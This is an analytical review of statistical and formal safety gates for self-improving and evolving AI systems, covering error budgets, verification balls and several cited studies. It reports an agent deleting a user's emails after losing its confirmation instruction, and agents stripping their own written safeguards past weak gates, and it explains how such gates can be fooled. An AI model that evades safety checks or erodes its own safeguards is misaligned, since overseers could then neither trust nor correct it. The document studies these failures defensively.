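A schedule also gives a population many chances to adapt to the test itself. Each tightening favours candidates that appear safer, and some will appear safer only because the test misses their faults. Their descendants can inherit that advantage through every later step. The final population will pass the final test, but its true rate of harm could be higher than the test measures.

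The rising threshold in the swarm experiments is even weaker as a safety standard, because it follows the population and has no target. If the median candidate stops improving at a mediocre level, the threshold stops rising too. A designer could add a minimum that the final population must reach, but the search might never reach it. Scheduled tightening also needs a graded measure of failure, as did the search that bred the failing maps closest to passing. A pass-or-fail safety check doesn't provide one.

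A more basic problem with coevolved criteria is that they discard tests that are too hard for every candidate. A maze that no robot can solve leaves no offspring, and POET rejects a course on which every controller scores too low. These rules make sense when tests are meant to teach, since candidates learn little from an impossible problem. In a safety test, however, a case that every candidate fails may reveal a fault that the whole population shares. Discarding that case would remove the evidence and let the candidates continue.

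The tests can also drift. A robot needs to solve only one of the current mazes, and may be unable to solve those from a thousand generations ago. POET likewise retires old courses without requiring later controllers to cross them. Two populations can keep meeting the criterion while both move away from anything the designer cares about, because the criterion refers only to the populations themselves.

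A designer could avoid both problems by keeping the safety test outside the evolving system and applying it unchanged throughout the run. A second criterion, for usefulness or difficulty, could tighten or coevolve as in these experiments. A candidate would have to pass both to reproduce. Evolving tests could still add cases to the safety test, as long as the program never dropped a case because every candidate failed it.

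This arrangement would keep the standard intact but lose the main benefit of a schedule, because the search would again need a seed that passes the full safety test, and enough of its altered copies would have to pass too. The schedule could still control how complicated the candidates are. A run might begin with very simple programs that are easy to show safe, as POET begins with flat ground, and allow more complicated ones later under the same standard. None of the experiments with moving criteria combined a fixed safety test with increasingly complicated programs, so they don't show how far such a search would get before the test stopped it.

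## What a safety-grade criterion demands and what it costs to check

Most of the criteria in these experiments test whether a candidate can do something, such as plant itself on matching ground or reach a point in a maze. One successful run shows that it can, and a failure wastes only computing time. A safety-grade criterion requires that a candidate almost never do something harmful, and a single harmless run is very weak evidence of that. A program that deletes the wrong file once in a million runs will almost certainly pass a test of ordinary length.

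The result also has to hold outside the test. A robot controller that never hits anyone in simulation still has to avoid people in a real building, whereas a creature that plants itself in Chromaria has met the criterion permanently because it never leaves that world. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, expect many of the near-term risks of open-ended search to come from moving its results out of simulation and into the real world.

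Some candidates also need checking before they run. In these experiments, a candidate usually runs first and is judged afterwards, which is too late if the run itself can do the damage. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore ask how a search could find desirable candidates without ever evaluating a catastrophic one, and they propose a benchmark for this problem. Before a run, a checker has only the candidate's code and the records of its relatives, and the change that distinguishes a copy from its parent may be what makes it dangerous.

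A candidate can also change after it passes. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that update their own memory, tools or instructions, treats these updates as a source of safety problems in their own right. In *Position*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had access to a user's email and an instruction to ask for confirmation before acting. When its working memory filled up, the process that condensed the memory dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting emails. A test at the start of the session would probably have found nothing wrong.

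Sheth and colleagues define the estimated risk of an artifact $A$ at time $t$ as

$$R_t(A) = \mathbb{E}[h(A) \mid M_t]$$

where $h(A)$ is the harm it does and $M_t$ is what an observer has learned so far. The artifact is acceptably safe if $R_t(A)$ is no more than a limit $\epsilon$. They point out that one artifact can meet the limit while a later one exceeds it, so a certificate issued early in a run doesn't cover what comes afterwards. A gate that tests every candidate separately avoids that mistake. But it still has to estimate the harm from candidates unlike any the observer has seen.

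### Control and creativity

Ecoffet and colleagues argue that open-ended search is harder to control than ordinary optimisation because the designer's influence is less direct. The designer may want useful and harmless robots, but the search responds only to its explicit incentives, such as a reward for novelty. If the resulting agents can learn, they also develop incentives of their own. For example, evolution selects for survival and reproduction, yet it produced humans who use birth control. A viability criterion can exclude a candidate that does harm during testing, but it doesn't determine what a learning candidate will pursue later.

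To illustrate the tension, Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and restricts what they tell one another. The free society may also discover and spread better ways to make weapons, while the controlled one may never get the technology.

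The comparison probably exaggerates how much a search would lose under a safety criterion. The central agency directs all research, whereas a criterion only forbids certain results and leaves the rest of the search free. A closer comparison is a free society that requires a licence for dangerous experiments. How much that society loses depends on how many useful discoveries require such experiments, and on how often the licensing office refuses harmless work because it can't distinguish it from dangerous work.

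Evidence from biology is mixed. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, so people can sometimes steer what evolution has produced. But cane toads released in Australia to control a pest failed to control it and did great ecological damage. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that the existing evidence doesn't settle whether the tension between creativity and control can be productively resolved.

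Sheth and colleagues make the stronger claim that speed, novelty and safety form a three-way tradeoff, in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. They call the tradeoff structural but give no proof or measurement of it. Their example is OpenClaw, the agent system involved in the email incident. It reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days, its registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills, and a security audit of the registry found 512 vulnerabilities. Security lagged behind growth, but the case doesn't show how much novelty a safer registry would have lost. Better checking methods could also improve safety without reducing speed or novelty, at least until a system is using the best methods available.

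A strict criterion is most justified when harm is irreversible and candidates can act outside a sandbox. Small risks add up because a search runs so many candidates. If each candidate had a one in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm, a run of 350,000 candidates, the length of a Chromaria run, would cause 35 such harms on average. Safety may also erode without anyone intending it. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) reports that agents that train themselves become less likely to refuse unsafe requests.

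A strict criterion can discard stepping stones, and the harm it prevents may be trivial if the candidates are game levels or pictures. Sheth and colleagues accept weaker guarantees in such cases and reserve the tightest limits for fields such as robotics and drug discovery. They acknowledge the objection that safety mechanisms could prove ineffective or too restrictive, and that excessive caution could delay valuable science. Open-ended methods can also make other AI systems safer by generating varied attacks to test them with. Sheth and colleagues reply that such benefits don't remove the need for safety analysis, which they distinguish from broad limits on development.

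Nobody has a good rule for choosing a point between the two. *SEA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark paper on self-evolving agents, warns that wider permissions give agents more room to evolve but raise the risk in proportion, and that there is not yet a principled way to match permissions to an agent's stage of development. Sheth and colleagues suggest, as one constraint, keeping exploration within a small distance of behaviours already known to be safe. The search would stall near its seed unless that set of safe behaviours grew. If each newly verified candidate extended it, the search could travel a long way in small steps, as Chromaria's creatures could when each success added new ground. Its speed would then depend on how long each candidate took to verify.

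### What a clean record proves

Suppose a candidate causes a specified harm with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent. It gets through $n$ trials without harm with probability $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$. To find the largest $p$ that is still plausible after a clean record, set this probability to 5% and solve:

$$e^{-np} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

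After $n$ trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. Drug researchers call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. Showing that a candidate fails less than once in a million trials takes about three million trials without a failure.

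At a tenth of a second per trial, the full test takes about three and a half days. Testing all 350,000 candidates in a run this way would take more than 3,300 years on one processor. Dangerous candidates take much less time to check. The program can reject one that fails in 1% of trials after 100 trials on average, so most of the computing time goes to candidates worth keeping.

The bound also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions in which the candidate will work and that someone would notice the harm. Three million repetitions of one scenario provide hardly any evidence about a different one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. Real-world trials can't safely provide the evidence, because a candidate with a failure rate of one in a million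 has a 95% chance of doing the harm at least once in three million trials. A simulation avoids this danger, but then its accuracy matters. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest studying that problem with two simulations, training in the cruder one and using the more detailed one as a stand-in for reality.

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered systems whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just met this limit would run for about 1.1 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average.

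Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut that resembles evolution. Testers run a program until it fails, fix the bug and repeat, then use the trend across versions to predict the reliability of the latest one. They extrapolated the trends for six programs to the same standard. Just waiting for the last bug that had to be fixed to reach it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Every altered copy in an evolving lineage is likewise a new version, and a good trend among its ancestors doesn't replace trials of the copy itself.

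Systems that act rarely but run quickly in a test are an exception. If a system receives one input a month and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's estimate falls to 16 days. They caution that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that the tester must also determine whether each answer is correct. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise considers only relatively modest levels of reliability to be scientifically justifiable. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful. He shows that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, but doubts that this would be practical in every case. For an open-ended search, a limit of one in a million may be feasible to check if the candidates are small programs in a fast simulator,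 but one in a billion needs a thousand times as many trials.

### Two different probabilities

The 5% in this calculation is easy to confuse with the one in a million. One in a million is the limit on how often a candidate may do harm. The 5% is the chance that the test passes a candidate whose failure rate is exactly at that limit. A test that requires three million clean trials gives these results:

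| Candidate's true failure rate | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|
| 2 in a million | 0.25% |
| 1 in a million | 5% |
| 1 in 2 million | 22% |
| 1 in 10 million | 74% |
| 1 in 100 million | 97% |

A candidate twice as safe as the standard requires fails this test more than three times out of four. To have a 90% chance of passing, it must be about 28 times as safe as required. A high standard of proof can therefore stall a search even when most candidates meet the underlying limit.

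Extra trials can correct some of this. If the test allows one failure in 4.74 million trials, a candidate at the limit still has a 5% chance of passing, but a candidate with a failure rate of one in 10 million now passes 92% of the time instead of 74%. This requires 58% more trials and is acceptable only if the failures happen where they do no harm.

A low false-accept rate doesn't guarantee that most of the candidates that pass are safe, either. Suppose 99% of a search's candidates are unsafe, failing twice in a million trials, and the rest are safe, failing once in 10 million. If the criterion requires three million clean trials, only 0.25% of the unsafe candidates pass, but there are so many of them that they make up a quarter of all those that pass.

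Every new candidate also adds another chance of a wrong pass. If 10,000 candidates were exactly at the limit, about 500 would pass. The test could keep the chance of even one wrong pass below 5% by allowing each candidate an error probability of 0.05 divided by 10,000. The number of trials needed per candidate grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so it would rise from 3 million to about 12.2 million. Greater confidence therefore takes relatively few extra trials, whereas cutting the permitted failure rate by a factor of ten always takes ten times as many.

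### From proofs to statistical certificates

Trials would be unnecessary if the checker could prove what a candidate will do. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after finding a formal proof that the change is useful. Wu, Yin and colleagues explain in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2026) that the proof must compare making the change with carrying on as before, including the search for further proofs. The program can reason about uncertain surroundings if it has a probabilistic model of them. In practice, the model and the proof are hard to obtain for a complicated learning system.

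A proof is attractive for safety because it could be available before the candidate runs and would cover every case in the model. But it would not cover errors in the model itself, and requiring proofs could reject nearly every useful candidate because nobody can find proofs for them. The Gödel machine's proofs also wouldn't establish safety, because they concern usefulness and a useful change can still be dangerous.

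Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test. Let $U(s)$ be the expected score of version $s$ of the system on a fixed evaluation, between 0 and 1. At attempt $k$, the program compares a candidate $c_k$ with the current version $s_k$. It accepts the candidate only if a test on fresh data shows that $U(c_k) > U(s_k)$, with a probability of at most $\alpha_k$ of accepting a candidate that is no better. These allowances come out of an error budget $\delta$ for the whole run:

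$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \alpha_k \le \delta$$

If the error probabilities $\alpha_k$ allowed for each attempt sum to at most $\delta$, the probability that the program ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement is also at most $\delta$, because the chance of making at least one mistake can't be larger than the sum of the chances of each. One suitable schedule is $\alpha_k = \delta/[k(k+1)]$. With $\delta$ = 5%, it allows 2.5% for the first attempt, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. Rejected candidates count as attempts too.

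One of their tests works like a series of bets. The program takes fresh examples one at a time and records the difference $X$ between the candidate's score and the current version's. It starts a running total at 1 and multiplies it by $1+\lambda X$ after each example, where $\lambda$ might be 0.2. If the candidate is no better, the total doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha_k$ is at most $\alpha_k$. The program accepts the candidate if the total reaches $1/\alpha_k$, which is 40 on the first attempt and 2,200 on the tenth. The candidate must not be able to change the test, the data or the record of the budget.

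Wu and colleagues tried the whole procedure on a real learning system, an image classifier trained on ImageNet-100. In each of two rounds, the program continued training the current version at three learning rates and picked the candidate that did best on a set of development images. It then compared that candidate with its parent on 25,000 random draws from another set, using a simpler test that counts the draws on which only one of the two is right.

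In the first round, the candidate was right and the parent wrong on 3,941 images, and the reverse was true on 954, so the program adopted the candidate. In the second round, the candidate had gained 0.43 percentage points on the development images, but the corresponding counts were 401 and 405, so the program kept the parent. On a third set of images, the original model scored 65.36%, the adopted one 77.35% and the rejected one 77.39%. Each confirmation test took about 31 seconds, compared with about 70 minutes of training per round.

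Two attempts are too few to measure how often the procedure makes mistakes, and an ordinary test with a fixed 5% allowance would have led to the same two decisions. Wu and colleagues now treat an earlier run of 40 proposals on the same image task as exploratory, because its records don't show that the two changes adopted in that run passed a valid test.

### The improvements it misses

Wu and colleagues also simulated runs in which they knew the true effect of every change. One task was to choose a setting for a numerical integration method by trying it on 36 functions. In 2,000 simulations of 40 rounds each, a quick screen on eight examples accepted at least one harmful change in 76.5% of runs. The statistical certificate never accepted one and finished with a slightly better success rate, 77.7% compared with 75.8%, but it used about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% test for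 each candidate did just as well with fewer evaluations than the certificate, and when the researchers required more accurate answers, even the quick screen made no mistakes.

In a second set of simulations, changes could be helpful, harmful or neutral. With the error budget, between 0.15% and 0.20% of runs accepted at least one change that wasn't an improvement, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% with the ordinary test. Almost all the mistakes the budget prevented were acceptances of neutral changes. But the runs with a budget ended with lower scores in all four settings and needed more evaluations.

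They lost most when improvements were small. Where the largest possible gain was 0.10, the budgeted runs accepted an average of 0.32 improvements and missed 17.4, while the ordinary test accepted 1.30. The shrinking allowance explains part of this. Wu and colleagues calculated the chance of accepting a gain of 0.10 from at most 512 observations, once a candidate had passed the initial screen:

| Attempt | Allowance | Chance with their test | Highest chance with any test |
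|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 2 | 0.83% | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| 10 | 0.045% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 4.0% |

Their test is far from the best possible, but by the fortieth attempt even the best test would miss 96% of these improvements. They also prove that if every attempt has the same cap on observations of this kind, the program will almost surely accept only finitely many changes, however long it runs. The proof gives no useful estimate of when the program will accept its last change. An impossibility theorem for safety classifiers concerns a similar conflict between limiting mistakes and continuing to accept changes.

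Raising the cap can postpone this kind of stall with a fairly modest increase in observations. A formula that Wu and colleagues give for a simpler test requires about 2,400 observations for a 90% chance of accepting a gain of 0.10 on the first attempt, and about 9,900 on the millionth. But the score can't go above 1, so gains of that size must run out, and the formula requires 100 times as many observations when the gain is ten times smaller. An open-ended search could avoid this problem if its criterion let candidates pass without improving on their parents.

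### Applying an error budget to safety

The certificate shows improvement in an average score, and Wu and colleagues state that it doesn't limit catastrophic losses. If scores range from 0 to 1, a harm that occurs once in a million cases can lower the average by at most one millionth. A candidate that causes such a harm but gains a percentage point on ordinary cases would still pass easily.

The same budget could cover a different claim, that each candidate's failure rate is below a fixed limit $\epsilon$. With a test that allows no failures, attempt $k$ would need about

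$$n_k = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha_k)}{\epsilon}$$

clean trials. For a limit of one in a million and a 5% budget, that is 3.7 million trials for the first candidate, 17 million for the thousandth and 31 million for the millionth. If every candidate gets fresh trials under the right conditions, the chance of ever passing one above the limit stays below 5%. The budget increases the cost per candidate about eightfold over a million attempts, which is small compared with the millions of trials that even the first one needs.

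The limit has to stay fixed from one generation to the next. Wu and colleagues credit Feng, Emerson and Simon with studying bio-creep, in which medical software can gradually get worse because each version only has to be not much worse than the last. If every offspring could have a failure rate 10% higher than its parent's, the rate could grow more than tenfold in 25 generations without any offspring breaking the rule.

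A search could save far more trials by reusing evidence than by adjusting the budget. If someone could prove that a change does not touch any part of a program that can delete files, the parent's clean record on deletions would still count for the offspring. The search would then need new trials only for changes that reach those parts, and could vary the rest of the program with little extra work.

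## Proofs and tests of whether a safety filter lets improvement continue

An error budget limits how many unsafe candidates a gate will ever pass, but a gate that rejects everything stays within any budget. Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, restates and tests a theory from a companion paper that adds a requirement to keep accepting. At step $n$, the gate has a false-accept rate $\delta_n$ and a true-accept rate $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ (short for "true positive rate"). Scrivens wants both of these to hold:

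$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\delta_n < \infty \qquad\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\mathrm{TPR}_n = \infty$$

If the false-accept rates have a finite sum, the gate will almost surely pass only finitely many unsafe changes. If its mistakes are also independent and none is certain, it has some chance of never passing one. A constant rate, however small, fails the finite-sum condition, because even one mistake per million unsafe changes adds up without limit. The second condition rules out stagnation. If the true-accept rates had a finite sum, the gate would almost surely stop accepting safe changes at some point.

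A filter can meet the safety condition by rejecting every candidate, or let improvement continue by accepting every candidate. Scrivens argues that no classifier can do both, but that a gate which verifies candidates can.

### Why a classifier's acceptances run out

A classifier judges each change from a set of measurements, such as summary statistics of a neural network's weights. The theorem assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, so that any range of measurements a safe change can produce, an unsafe one can produce too. It also assumes that the allowed risk falls as a power of $n$ greater than one, $\delta_n \le c/n^p$ with $p > 1$. The proof then takes four steps:

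1. Let $\Lambda(x)$ be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the measurement $x$ is among safe changes than among unsafe ones. If the classifier accepts every $x$ in a region $A_n$, then $\delta_n$ is the probability that an unsafe change lands in $A_n$. $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ is the total of $\Lambda$ over the same region, weighted by how common each $x$ is among unsafe changes.
2. A region that unsafe changes rarely enter can contain many safe ones only if $\Lambda$ is very large there. The theorem assumes that $\Lambda$ is seldom very large, in the sense that the average of $\Lambda^\alpha$ over unsafe changes is finite for some large enough $\alpha$.
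3. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the average of a product, then gives $\mathrm{TPR}_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\beta}$, where $\beta = 1 - 1/\alpha$ and $C$ doesn't depend on $n$.
4. Substituting the risk schedule gives $\mathrm{TPR}_n \le C c^{\beta} n^{-p\beta}$. These terms have a finite sum whenever $p\beta > 1$, which holds if $\alpha > p/(p-1)$.

For example, suppose the measurement is a single score that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for unsafe changes and on 1 for safe ones, so the separation $\Delta$ between the two centres is 1. Suppose also that the allowed risk falls as $1/n^2$ and adds up to 1 over the whole run. With $\alpha = 3$, the inequality caps the sum of the true-accept rates at about 7. The best possible classifier reaches a sum of just under 4, with about 3.5 of that in the first hundred steps.

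### The ceiling over a fixed number of steps

Real runs end, so Scrivens also gives a ceiling for a run of $N$ steps with a total risk budget $B$. For bell curves, the best classifier accepts every score above a threshold, and the best way to spend the budget is to allow the same risk $B/N$ at each step. The highest possible total of true-accept rates is

$$U^*(N,B) = N\,\Phi\!\left(\Delta + \Phi^{-1}(B/N)\right)$$

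where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$.

With a million steps, a budget of 1 and a separation of 1, the filter may accept an unsafe change with probability one in a million at each step. That puts the threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe score, or 3.75 above the average safe score. About 87 in a million safe changes score that high, so the filter can accept at most about 87 useful changes over the whole run. A verifier that accepted half of the safe changes would accept 500,000.

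Both totals assume that every step offers a safe change. In Scrivens's simplest test system, only about 19% of changes are safe, which would cut the 87 to about 17. A budget of 1 also isn't very strict, because if every proposal were unsafe, the chance of at least one mistake in the run would be about 63%. With a budget of 0.01, the ceiling falls to 2.

The ceiling rises with the length of the run, from 9 at a hundred steps to 18 at a thousand and 87 at a million. This is consistent with the theorem about finite sums because each figure comes from a different risk schedule. A designer who plans for a million steps can spread the risk budget evenly over them, but then has none left for the next step. If the run never stops, the designer has to commit to one schedule forever, and if that schedule falls as $1/n^2$, the total never reaches 4.

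The finite total also depends on how fast the risk falls. Scrivens describes power-law schedules as covering all practically relevant budgets, but the theorem does not cover a schedule that falls more slowly. Suppose $\delta_n$ is proportional to $1/(n \ln^2 n)$ from the second step on, which still has a finite sum. If the threshold is $z$, every accepted score is at least $e^{\Delta z - \Delta^2/2}$ times as common among safe changes as among unsafe ones, so $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ is at least that many times $\delta_n$. Since $z$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, this factor eventually outgrows $\ln^2 n$, and the true-accept rates have an infinite sum. An ordinary classifier then meets both conditions, but with a total budget of 1 and a separation of 1, it would accept only about nine safe changes in the first million steps. The ceiling is therefore a better guide than the impossibility theorem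 to what a designer would lose.

### More evidence about each candidate

The calculation also fixes how much the classifier learns about each candidate. If the gate can take several independent measurements and average them, the separation grows with the square root of their number:

| Measurements per candidate | Separation | Ceiling in a million steps, budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 87 |
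| 4 | 2 | 2,900 |
| 9 | 3 | 40,000 |
| 16 | 4 | 226,000 |
| 25 | 5 | 597,000 |

With 25 measurements, the classifier could overtake the verifier that accepts half of the safe changes. Even under the $1/n^2$ schedule, about 51 measurements at the millionth step would be enough for the classifier to accept half of the safe changes, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Wu and colleagues' proof that a gate eventually stops accepting also depended on a cap on observations.

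This solution requires measurements that give information about the harm itself. If a harm occurs once in a million trials, a single measurement with a separation of 1 might take millions of trials.

### A ball around a known safe point

The verifier that Scrivens proposes doesn't estimate whether a change is safe. It checks whether the change is small enough that it can't be unsafe. It starts from a controller with parameters $\theta_0$ that a simulator has tested on a fixed list of scenarios. The smallest distance to any obstacle in those tests is the margin, $m$. The Lipschitz constant, $L$, is a limit on how far the robot's path can shift for each unit of change in the parameters. The gate accepts a new controller $\theta$ if

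$$\|\theta - \theta_0\| < r = \frac{m}{L}$$

Inside this ball the path shifts by less than $m$, so the robot can't reach an obstacle in any of the listed scenarios. In one test the margin $m$ was 0.326 and $L$ was 44.57, so the radius was 0.0073. Checking a candidate took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for a simulation.

If $L$ is correct, the false-accept rate is exactly zero. As long as mutations are small enough to land in the ball, the true-accept rate stays above zero, and its sum is infinite. But the gate can meet both conditions even if it only ever accepts tiny variations on one controller. In a test of directed improvement, a search inside a single ball improved performance by about 3% and used 95% of the radius. That left the search almost no room to continue, although the gate would have kept accepting changes indefinitely.

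The ball also shows how narrow the impossibility theorem is. A yes-or-no rule computed from a controller's parameters is an ordinary classifier, and this one has no false accepts. The theorem assumes an overlap between safe and unsafe controllers that doesn't exist for a gate that can see all the parameters, because the ball contains safe controllers and no unsafe ones. The theorem doesn't apply when the gate has enough information to determine whether a controller is safe, as it also does when it runs the full simulator.

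### How far a chain of balls can travel

To get beyond the first ball, Scrivens moves the centre. The search improves the controller inside the ball, the simulator tests the best result in full, and the program computes a new margin, constant and radius around it. These are the results of ten such rounds on a simulated point robot among obstacles and on Reacher, a two-jointed arm in the MuJoCo physics simulator:

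| System | Margin, first to last | Radius, first to last | Final distance from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0.357 to 0.050 | 0.050 to 0.007 | 0.120 |
| Arm, no obstacles | 2.88 to 5.61 | 0.074 to 0.780 | 1.430 |
| Arm with obstacles | 0.046 to 0.001 | 0.084 to 0.005 | 0.319 |

The arm without obstacles was the only system whose safety margin kept growing. Its safety rule required an average reward of at least −20, so getting better at the task also made it safer by definition. In the other two systems, the controllers improved by moving closer to obstacles, which reduced the margin. The arm with obstacles got only 0.008 further from its starting point in its last three rounds, after its reward had stopped rising.

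A chain can stall this way even if it goes on forever. If $L$ is constant and each round uses up a share $f$ of the remaining margin, the total distance is at most

$$f r_0\left(1 + (1-f) + (1-f)^2 + \cdots\right) = r_0$$

which is the radius of the first ball. To travel far, the search needs a direction that improves the controller without eating into the margin. It also has to stay within one connected region of safe controllers, as with the clusters of viable designs in percolation theory. Each new centre costs another full test, so smaller balls make the same journey more expensive.

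The radius shrinks quickly as networks get larger if $L$ has to be proved. For a controller with 17,408 parameters, estimating $L$ from sampled changes gave a radius of 0.024, while the provable bound gave 0.00003. The estimates are less reliable, however. On the arm with obstacles, one of five runs made six false accepts in 400 checks, despite a safety factor of 2.5 on the estimated $L$.

Scrivens also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, for 200 steps. The ball check accepted 158 steps. The other 42 left the ball and were tested on ten adversarial prompts. All 42 passed, and each became the centre of a new ball. The model moved 234 times the ball's radius. If that is the net distance, most of it must have come from the 42 steps that the ball did not cover, so the ten prompts were the only safety test for most of that distance.

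A second run used a test of 50 prompts, which rejected 20 of the 49 steps it examined. The final model still failed the test, with a score of 0.98. Scrivens maintains that the guarantee doesn't depend on the choice of test, but this outcome is hard to reconcile with a false-accept rate of zero. The score appears to be the share of prompts that the model handled safely, so it can jump after an arbitrarily small change in the weights, and no finite Lipschitz constant can bound such a jump.

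### The tests on classifiers

Most of the classifier experiments used the point robot, whose controller has 240 parameters. Scrivens counts 18 configurations: three gates designed for the task, and five kinds of classifier that each used three descriptions of the controller. One of the task gates, which never changed after training, passed 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones over 500 steps. Another retrained on new data every 50 steps and rejected everything after step 42. A deep neural network classified all 1,000 of its training examples correctly but passed many unsafe changes in the test.

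The experiments also covered three safety methods from reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and reward. All three accepted unsafe changes when they judged candidates from short simulations, but two of them accepted none when they used the full simulator. Five kinds of classifier also failed on each of three MuJoCo tasks, but the measured separation between safe and unsafe changes there was below 0.1, so the classifiers had very little signal for telling them apart.

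Scrivens generated artificial data with separations of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 to rule out low separation as the cause. At 2.0, the best classifier passed 86.4% of safe changes and 18.5% of unsafe ones. Scrivens counts this as a failure because a constant 18.5% risk, summed over endless steps, is infinite. But any classifier with a fixed threshold and some false accepts would fail for that reason. Lowering the allowed risk during the run would have tested the theorem more directly. Over 500 steps with a risk budget of 1, the ceiling at this separation is 95 useful acceptances, so a classifier could still accept many useful changes in a short run.

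The comparison with the ball is also uneven because the classifiers on the point robot were tested on mutations about 30 times larger than those in the ball's main test. The ball accepted all 500 small mutations and all were safe, so a gate that accepted everything would have done just as well. The mutations can't have built on one another, since most controllers would have left the ball after about three steps of that size. When the mutations were as large as those used to test the classifiers, the ball accepted none. Scrivens puts its acceptance rate at that size below one in a million, and for the radius of 0.0073 the rate is closer to one in $10^{267}$.

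Both of Scrivens's papers are single-author preprints, and no peer-reviewed version, published reply or independent replication seems to have appeared. Scrivens reports that all the experiments take two to three hours on one graphics processor, so replicating them would take little compute. The inequality in the theorem is standard and easy to check, but the claim that verification allows unbounded improvement has much weaker support.

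### Limits on proof as a gate

A proof about behaviour could in principle certify a complete rewrite, whereas a ball can certify only small changes. The blog post *safe recursive self improvement with verified compilers* suggests compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code, as a test case. Developers already use compilers to build improved versions of those same compilers. A verified compiler comes with a proof that the translated program does what the source specifies, and a new version could satisfy the same specification with entirely different code.

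This works only where someone can write the specification and find the proof. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no gate that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. For any gate that always finishes, they construct a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected, so the gate is wrong either way. Adding randomness doesn't help if the gate must still be right at least two thirds of the time on every candidate.

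Scrivens's ball avoids this result because it doesn't try to accept every safe controller. A search can continue with a gate that rejects most good candidates, as long as the gate accepts enough of the others. Moser and colleagues also show that the guarantees return if the gate limits how long it runs each candidate and how many it considers, and then checks them all, but the guarantees then cover only the score within those limits. They construct a series of updates in which that score rises every time while the true score falls.

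Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that a safety certificate can last only if a system has stopped changing what it computes. The proof concerns an algorithm that must predict, for any self-modifying program, whether the next version will still be safe. It doesn't rule out checking each new version after it is written but before it runs, or allowing only changes that a checker can handle. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as giving up generality, which the designer of a limited search may be willing to do.

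A correct proof may leave out the part of the system that matters. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a gate with five acceptance rules, which its developers proved by enumerating a small, finite model. They acknowledge that the model covers how the components coordinate but not the learned function that scores candidates, and that all their results come from their own tests.

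### A tradeoff measured on AI agents

*Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) provides evidence from language-model agents that rewrite their own instructions. Each agent began with four written safeguards, such as a rule to check who owns a password before using it. In the main experiments, the proposed change at each step was to delete one safeguard, and a gate compared the old and new instructions on a fresh batch of tasks. Many deletions did no visible harm because another safeguard still prevented the misuse. The paper calls these deletions "masked".

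They compared a greedy gate, which accepts any version that solves more tasks in the batch, with one that requires a statistically significant gain. They also measured how often each gate accepted a real improvement of 7.5 percentage points:

| Gate | Masked deletions accepted | Real improvements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Significant at 5% | 5% | 8% |
| Significant at 20% | 17% | 54% |
| Greedy | 63% | 96% |

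The strictest gate kept the safeguards largely because it accepted very few changes of any kind. Five of the six runs with the greedy gate ended without enough safeguards to prevent the harm, compared with none of the six under the 5% test. The middle row corresponds to a separation of about 1 in Scrivens's formula, the value used to calculate the ceiling of 87.

When the safeguards slowed the agent down, larger batches made it more likely to lose them, because deleting a safeguard produced a real gain that was easier to detect with more tasks. At one level of slowdown, all six agents under the significance gate stayed protected with batches of 20 tasks, but all six lost protection with batches of 40. These batches mostly measured success, and extra measurements help a safety gate only if they measure harm.

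Testing for harm as well didn't solve the problem. One gate checked every task in its batch that could reveal misuse, yet it accepted three deletions in a row without detecting any new harm. The final instructions led to misuse in 2.5% of runs with the original model, but in 57.5% with a weaker one. A count of false accepts under the original model would have stayed at zero while the protection weakened. In tests by So and colleagues, the safeguards survived if the gate protected their text from editing, or if it tested each new version with one safeguard removed at a time.

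### Accepted changes and new kinds of candidate

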